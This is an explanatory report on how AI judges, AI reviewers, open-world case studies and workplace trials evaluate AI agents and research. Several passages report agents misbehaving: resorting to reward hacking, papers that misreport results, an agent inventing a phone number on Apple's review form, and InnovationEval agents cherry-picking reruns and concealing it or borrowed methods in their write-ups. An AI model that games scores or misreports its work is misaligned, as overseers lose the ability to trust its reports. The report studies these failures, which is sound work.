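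The length bias in AI judges has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five newer language models penalised them, so padding can now make a good answer lose. An evaluator who still deducts marks for length to offset the old bias could make the new one worse.

Tone still has a large effect. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models had a similar weakness. Part of the drop may be justified, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear. Decision models and language models again tended to make mistakes on the same prompts.

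AI judges also choose formatted text more often than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with text in markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. Four of five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for people. The human figure comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A judge may also favour its own work or that of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on HealthBench by comparing each judge's marks with a panel's, after adjusting for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves.

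Objective criteria did not remove self-preference. On a coding benchmark, judges had to decide whether programs met the requirements of particular tests. When programs failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass one it had written as one written by an unrelated model. Such mistakes were rare, since its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On another benchmark, a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A panel helps because judges from different families favour different work.

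Lin found no self-preference and no reward for length. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but earned about the same marks. A judge that can compare an answer with an official one is probably less prone to such preferences. The study covered only one model from each family, so it cannot rule out these preferences in general.

These results matter for FrontierScience, where GPT-5 marks answers from GPT-5 and its successors. Self-preference would raise OpenAI's scores, while the removal of problems that its models found easy would lower them. It is unclear which effect is larger.

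### An AI reviewer of research papers

Research papers are harder for an AI to judge, partly because they can describe experiments that nobody ran. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ResearchArena, in which three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript scored them on a scale of 0 to 10. To check its scores, the team also gave it 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

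| Reviewer | Mean score of 100 accepted papers | Mean score of 100 rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6.54 | 5.02 | 1.52 |
| AI reviewer | 5.59 | 5.34 | 0.25 |

The AI reviewer's scores vary slightly less, but that explains little of the difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spreads on the ResearchArena project page imply that human reviewers score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 91% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI reviewer and 50% for a coin flip.

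The comparison favours the humans because ICLR uses their scores to decide which papers to accept. A fairer test would compare the AI reviewer with a second group of people who had no part in the decisions.

Zhang and colleagues also read the AI reviews and classified each as recommending acceptance or rejection. The AI reviewer recommended accepting 76% of the accepted human papers and 52% of the rejected ones. These rates are t and f in the earlier formula for correcting a judge's scores. The reviewer recommended accepting 41% of the papers by Claude Code, the strongest agent, so the formula puts the share of good papers at (0.41 − 0.52) / (0.76 − 0.52), or about −46%. A negative share is impossible, so the error rates on human papers don't apply to papers by agents. Fiedler found the same problem when AI judges marked biology answers from different models.

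Claude Code's papers scored 5.45 on average, about the same as a typical ICLR submission. But when the team compared the papers with their code and logs, they found that 31% of Claude Code's papers misreported both the results and the experimental setup, compared with 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The team judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

Three AI reviewers with access to the code and logs gave Claude Code's papers a lower average score of 4.59. The access probably helped, since these reviewers caught many fabricated results, but they also differed greatly in strictness. Across all the papers, Codex gave an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, Claude Code's average would have been 6.2. The drop alone therefore doesn't show how much difference the code and logs made.

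### Turning rubrics into programs

Another proposal is to remove the AI judge from the marking. In *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), a model translates each criterion once into a short Python program, which then marks every response by the same visible rules. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, the program could deduct points from a response that recommends amoxicillin without a warning.

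The team tested nine sets of programs on three benchmarks. The table shows how often each method preferred the better of two responses.

| Benchmark | Best set of programs | Small AI judge with the written criteria | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 53% | 52% | 64% |
| HelpSteer (assistant responses) | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 91% | 76% | 90% |

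The fastest programs took less than a hundredth of a second per response and were 192 times as fast as the small judge. But these accuracy figures overstate how well the method works, because a different set of programs did best on each benchmark. The set that scored 91% on arguments scored only 42% on medical advice. An evaluator with no human preferences to check against wouldn't know which set to use.

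Programs may also fail to recognise good advice in unfamiliar wording. Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to pass the checks without meeting their purpose. The method suits criteria that are already close to checkable, such as whether a response includes a required table. Assessing whether a research plan addresses the right question still requires a judge.

### What agreement with people proves

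Most of these studies count a judge as correct when it matches human verdicts, which are imperfect. Suppose two experts are equally reliable, make independent mistakes, and agree on 71% of pass/fail verdicts, the same rate as GDPval's experts. Each must then be right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71), so a perfect judge would agree with either expert only about 82% of the time. A judge that agreed with one of them 90% of the time would have to share some of that expert's mistakes.

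High agreement can also come from a shortcut. One benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch used contains answers to everyday questions, some from ChatGPT and some from Reddit users. The judges matched the human labels 65% to 72% of the time, while individual raters matched their fellow raters only 55%. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scored 68%. On another benchmark, always giving the same mark beat most of the judges. A report of a judge's agreement with people should therefore include the score of a baseline that ignores the content of the work.

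When a test is meant to predict which chat response people will like, their preferences are the ground truth, so an AI judge that matches them is accurate. Agreement with human raters is much weaker evidence that a judge can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion, because a polished but wrong report can mislead both the raters and the judge.

Evaluators can partly get around this by planting faults in good work, so that they know the correct verdict whatever the raters think. Lin's blank sheets and official answers are a weak version of this check, because they would expose a judge that gave everything the same mark but not one that missed a subtle error. Planted faults also have to resemble the mistakes that models make, and evaluators can only plant the kinds they know about. To catch other kinds, they still depend on human verdicts, which critiques and debates between models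 are meant to improve.

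## Case studies of open-ended research and real-world projects

Evaluators can also give an agent a long project and study closely what it does. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation and list five features that such tests tend to have. The work takes place in the real world instead of a sealed test environment, it would take a person days or weeks, and the test has only one task or a few. People may help when the agent gets stuck. Evaluators learn mainly from qualitative analysis of the agent's logs, the record of everything it did, rather than from an average score.

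A test can lack some of these features and still count. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude work in a sealed environment to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into software a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues count this test because it was a single long task with some human help and a detailed analysis.

They describe evaluation methods as a rough five-level scale and think the later levels become more important as models reach top scores on the earlier ones.

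| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question-and-answer benchmarks | GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | Users rarely ask multiple-choice questions |
| 2. Open-ended chat benchmarks | WildBench | Only short exchanges |
| 3. Agent benchmarks that check the outcome | SWE-bench | No information on how the agent got there |
| 4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time-horizon tests | Predefined tasks in a sealed environment |
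| 5. Open-world evaluations | Carlini's compiler | Hard to repeat, and unsuited to comparing models |

GDPval falls between levels because experts grade its long tasks by hand, as in an open-world evaluation, but look at the finished work and not the logs.

A benchmark estimates average performance over many tasks, while an open-world evaluation is meant to show the best an agent can do when it has a large budget and people remove irrelevant obstacles. One success shows that the work is possible, but one failure is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because another attempt or better instructions might have worked. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against using the method to rank models, since results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

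Without a fixed pass mark, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same project. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000 in model use to build and could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but users complained that it failed out of the box on "hello world", the traditional beginner's program. The project was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but less so as a test of whether they produce usable software.

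The amount of human help matters just as much. In another project that Kapoor and colleagues describe, researchers asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and resorted to reward hacking when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues founded CRUX, a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. In its first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team asked for a simple app because it was less interested in the code than in a developer's other tasks, such as setting up certificates that prove who made the app, putting a privacy policy on a public web page, preparing screenshots, filling in Apple's questionnaires and passing Apple's review.

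The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple. The team spent about eight hours and $50 on setup, and did two dry runs without Apple's submission and review process. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

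The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, without being told to, and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days of checking would have cost $8,400 at the first rate and $720 at the second.

The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of the Apple account credentials, so a team member had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. The team intervened five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules or faults in the test setup. For example, Apple deliberately blocks automated clicks on some security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart.

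A program that checked only whether the app had reached the store would have recorded a success. Apple didn't catch the invented phone number, and the team found it only in a later review of the logs. A coding benchmark would have missed both errors, because it has no accounts to lose track of and no forms to fill in. It also wouldn't have measured the cost of waiting. However, an ordinary software test might have caught the app's broken sound switch.

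The test setup may have contributed to the phone number error. The team had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. The team disclosed the test because it thinks hiding one from a frontier model is increasingly hopeless, and because completing a task shows that an agent is able to do it, whether or not it knew about the test. The second reason applies to the agent's ability to publish an app, but not to its honesty in filling in a form.

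Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent's ability to answer them remained untested. Even so, the result suggested that spammers could soon submit thousands of apps for about $25 each, and the team told Apple four weeks before publishing.

### Two shadow evaluations

Research has no clear end point, unlike publishing an app, where anyone can check whether it is in the App Store. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research through "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

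The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The authors wrote down their main question without hinting at promising approaches.

The first paper, "Personas", examines whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, "TabPFN", is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models become less accurate when new data differ too much from the examples they were given, and nobody may know the correct answers until much later. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but stays silent when a change in the data is harmless, such as a switch of units.

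Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 in model credit, separate credit for computing hardware and access to the open web. The agents originally had five days. By the end of the fifth, both had submitted papers that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked both agents to rewrite their papers to make them more readable.

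One author of each paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas version, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN version.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
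| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (Reject) | 1 out of 6 (Strong Reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen considered it a near copy of published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on data with real changes.

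The Personas agent trained models on text with five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait. Africa warned that this could be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed. Africa also saw no good reason for choosing those five traits.

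The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. When four rented computers kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The Personas agent also produced a minor finding that interested Africa. Training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully in general, although training on the answers themselves can.

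Before the experiment, the median prediction among 12 of the paper's coauthors and collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Of the 11 who answered a question about it, 9 expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

### What went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and identified five kinds of failure.

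| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | They added caveats or chose less ambitious hypotheses instead of redesigning the experiments |
| Ineffective backtracking | They reran individual experiments but never restarted the project |
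| Poor awareness of resources | Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline |
| Instruction drift | Both exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them, and one never used the paid review it had been given |

These failures made one another worse. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, although it had more than 100 hours left. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas and rejected them after weak tests, they ended up with the least interesting ones.

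The team then repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold gave it a fresh AI review and started it again. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. But it found a dataset with real changes, whereas the Opus agent had used artificial changes for nearly everything.

The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Nearly 100 hours went unused. Prompting an agent to spend more would have helped in the first two runs but made this one worse, so the problem seems to be planning.

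### Why good criticism changed so little

Each agent could consult three outside reviewing tools and a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance.

Its objections were also similar to the experts'. Like Africa, it objected that the Personas traits were hand-picked, and added that they were the easiest possible case. On TabPFN, it pointed out that six failed statistics did not prove that looking inside the model gave no advantage, which was Nguyen's main objection.

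Kirgis and colleagues think the agents' main failure was not recognizing which criticisms mattered most. The reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Suppose a review lists 12 faults, one of which is that the data cannot answer the question. An agent that fixes only the other 11 will seem to have made great progress, but the paper will still deserve rejection.

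Adding a caveat was also an easy way to deal with a serious objection. If a reviewer says the evidence doesn't support a claim, the agent can collect better evidence or weaken the claim. The agents kept weakening their claims until the papers were honest but had little substance. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly, but gave it the lowest possible score.

The verdicts were also too mild. "Weak Reject" suggests that a paper needs only some improvement, but the experts saw nothing close to publishable. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

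The agents had already abandoned their best ideas by the time the first reviews arrived. They could have started again with subagents given no information about the earlier attempts, but they rarely did. The test may have encouraged this because it required a paper and offered no way to give up, which made a thorough negative result an obvious way to finish.

The agents did respond well to some criticism. After its first review, the Personas agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It also compared its method with a rival under equal conditions, and the result overturned its main claim. During the extra day, it spent nine hours on a new method, which also failed. The agents seem to have coped with requests for specific experiments but struggled when they needed a better idea.

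The team could not agree on a deeper explanation. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their first conclusions. These explanations suggest different remedies, since an agent locked into its first conclusions might only need to start over.

The experiment also does not show that the AI reviewers could recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. If such reviewers turn out to be reliable, developers could use them as graders in training, and agents might improve quickly. But AI reviewers can be too generous. The one in the ResearchArena experiment recommended accepting about half of the human-written papers that a leading conference had rejected.

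### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also sets agents a research problem that people have already solved, but it scores them by measurement. Owen and Bye chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

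The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's technique achieves:

(agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

For example, if the baseline were 50 points and SDPO reached 60, a technique that reached 51.5 would score 15%. Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Even with a numerical measure, the evaluators had to use judgement. A generous reading would have given Sol 35%. But its technique made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared the techniques after similar running times. They also left out gains that came from outside the task's rules. The remaining gains seem to have come from copying older methods.

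Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best ones. This can make a useless technique look good. If its results vary at random around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average.

The logs show that both agents recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also described their techniques at length without making clear that the techniques had little effect or borrowed from existing work. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully,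 which reduces its value.

By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents could still write a paper about a negative result, while InnovationEval counted it as a failure. The finding also depends on how reward hacking is defined, because some of the team thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to it.

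Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering its details, so the test could no longer measure whether they could invent the technique. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full paper. The agents therefore struggled to make the idea work even when they had it.

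The agents in the shadow evaluations did strong engineering, but they only had to get their experiments to run and produce results. Reproducing SDPO's gains also requires getting many details right.

The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, so the question stayed hidden for only a few months. Evaluators can choose a new paper for each generation of models, but then a higher score might only mean that the new question was easier. Reusing an old question gives an unfair advantage to models that have seen the answer. To measure a trend, evaluators would need several new questions each time and a way to match their difficulty.

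*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an earlier benchmark, used the same basic design on a larger scale. It divided five published conference papers into 39 smaller tasks. Agents received each paper's data, tests and baseline methods, but not the new method the paper proposed. Because the papers were already public, some models may have learned those methods in training.

### Blind peer review

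Another way to judge AI-written research is to submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't know an AI wrote it. In 2025, Sakana's system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

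This method keeps reviewers from marking a paper down because an AI wrote it or because they would have done the research differently. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends relying more on the ways people already judge one another's work, such as conference awards, law reviews and short-story contests. It cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Judges had refined those criteria over decades, and a proof is either valid or not.

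Conference reviewing is much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Each committee therefore accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing that many at random would have disagreed on about 37.5%, so the real committees did only somewhat better than chance.

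Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also reports every submission. Reviewers usually spend only a few hours on a paper and don't have to check every detail, so they can miss inflated results like those Epoch AI found by reading its agents' logs.

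| | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluation | Blind peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the result | A measured gain | Authors of a human paper on the same question | Conference reviewers |
| Main strength | One scale for the agent's technique and the human one | Graders know the question in depth | Graders don't know that an AI wrote the paper |
| Main weakness | Suits only questions with a numerical result | Graders know, and may prefer their own approach | Verdicts vary, and failures can go unreported |

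Kirgis and colleagues see their method as complementing the others. Evaluators could also combine the methods, for example by sending outside experts a shadow evaluation's paper along with human-written papers on the same subject.

### Objections and replies

Two rejected papers are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent with a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, and one with a 75% chance would do so about 6% of the time. The logs add some evidence, because the same failures recurred across five runs, including two trial runs. But the team read the logs after forming its expectations, and acknowledges that it may have noticed the failures it expected more readily. Larger samples would take a lot of time, since the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs alone.

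The graders are another weakness. They were coauthors of the evaluation, had answered the same questions themselves, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa's review includes a comment, marked as something to leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An ordinary reviewer would have had no reason to think this.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that both papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge the released material. Outsiders can check only one of the two agent papers, because the human TabPFN paper is not yet public. Still, some faults don't depend on the grader's taste. Both agent papers were too long for the conference, and the Personas paper had no charts in its main text, while the human version had 15.

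The evaluators, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and want to include "adversarial collaborators" in the core team of future studies.

A reader of their essay objected that the test measured OpenClaw as much as the model, because a scaffold affects how an agent keeps track of time and goals. OpenClaw did have a serious conflict with Anthropic's reasoning models, which forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run. The agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the TabPFN run had the same kinds of failure as the Personas run despite having more restarts, and so did the repeat in Codex. OpenClaw had also worked well enough to publish the iPhone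 app.

These replies make it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but a better scaffold might still help. The repeat covered only one paper, and the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw. The setup also matters, since Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in the trial runs when its reasoning was switched off. The team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and solved none of the main problems.

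The human authors spent months on their papers, compared with six days for the agents, and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and that those authors had helped to set the budgets. The Opus agents also left most of their credit unspent. More time would probably have made the agents' papers longer without improving them.

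Perhaps the most important objection is that AI could speed up AI research without handling open-ended questions well. Many improvements, such as making models run faster, have a clear measure of success. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on these but think the remaining work would limit the overall pace. If AI made half of all research work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go only about twice as fast. We don't know how much research depends on open-ended questions, and two case studies aren't enough to find out.

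### Later models

Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's performance on InnovationEval, so its failure there is weak evidence of what an unrestricted model could do.

In June, METR (2026) found that a related model, Claude Mythos 5, completed some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could complete. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. By September, METR was using a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. In a November summary, METR described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to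 be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the summary before METR approved it.

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They do not seem to have published results from these yet, so the published shadow evaluations cover only models whose developers have since released better ones.

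## Field trials and workplace records

The agents in these case studies worked largely alone, but most people use AI on work they direct themselves. Researchers can study that kind of use without writing a rule for success. The worker decides when a task is finished, the workplace's usual reviewers decide whether to accept it, and the researcher records how long it took. For the Helm documentation, this could mean letting the maintainers use AI on a random half of their pages and comparing the hours until each page was merged.

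Somebody still judges the quality of the work, and a tired reviewer may approve weak pages. The result also measures a person and a tool together, so it doesn't show what the tool could do alone.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was the change in average time per task:

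S = (time with AI allowed / time with AI disallowed) − 1

The measured time included responding to reviewers' comments, so a careless first draft would add to it later. The developers also defined their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting one job into three. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Those counts can mislead. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work, yet their tasks took 19% longer (S = +19%).

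The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers could generally estimate fairly well, as their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare their impressions with. Some also found work easier with AI, and may have mistaken that ease for speed.

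Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output or idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also attribute the slowdown to the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, and to the developers' own expertise, which left less for AI to add. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. As a measure of AI's usefulness, the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between believed and measured speed still matters for every survey of AI users.

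### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
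| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The original group's estimate reversed sign, from 19% longer to 18% shorter, although the new interval includes zero. A literature review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), incorrectly states that the estimate was "essentially unchanged".

METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

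In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for a total saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving is 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, it estimated a speed-up of only about 20%. Its author does not offer this as a best guess, and the calculation can't recover data on tasks that nobody submitted.

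A second problem is that some developers now run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works. If three tasks overlap in one afternoon, it isn't obvious how to measure the time each took. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so tasks that took the same time may not have been done equally well.

Each of METR's proposed fixes has a drawback. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even more lopsided and the estimate less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from selecting them, but evaluators would then have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as finishing them, which the method was meant to avoid. The trial design works best when developers don't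 care whether they use AI, so it became less informative as the tools became useful.

### Surveys and output counts

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but METR's first trial is a strong reason to distrust them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to them.

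In a later survey, METR asked separately about speed and value, which can differ greatly. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using an agent to make 20 charts that would have taken a day by hand. The speed-up is about eightfold, but the gain in value is much smaller because without AI the researcher would have made only the two charts that mattered.

Output counts don't depend on people's impressions, but extra lines of code, such as the 47% noted earlier, can inflate them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that researchers' effective output had more than doubled under every economic model tried. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. Others at METR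 disagree with the conclusion.

### Three laboratories in autumn 2026

The companies that build frontier models have much richer records. Three sets of figures from these companies came out between September and November 2026, and they seem at first to conflict.

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the method used in September, in which an AI judge reviews the work and decides whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October,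 up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These overall figures don't show the wide gap, noted earlier, between monitoring training runs (79%) and writing inference code (25%).

The September rates leave out tasks whose outcome the judge couldn't establish. If the November rates do too, they probably underrepresent fuzzy tasks, as benchmarks do. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. The high rate for monitoring might also be inflated because an agent that reports no problems in a training run will usually be right, and people may not notice the problems it misses.

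Changes in the success rate over time are also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. The rate will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstate it if they learn to delegate the jobs agents are good at.

Google DeepMind examined the pace of its overall progress and reported in October that the pace had not increased significantly. However, in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help is compatible with a steady trend if each advance takes more work than the last, since progress might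 have slowed without the help. The interview is weak evidence against the October finding because a statement in an interview is not a measurement.

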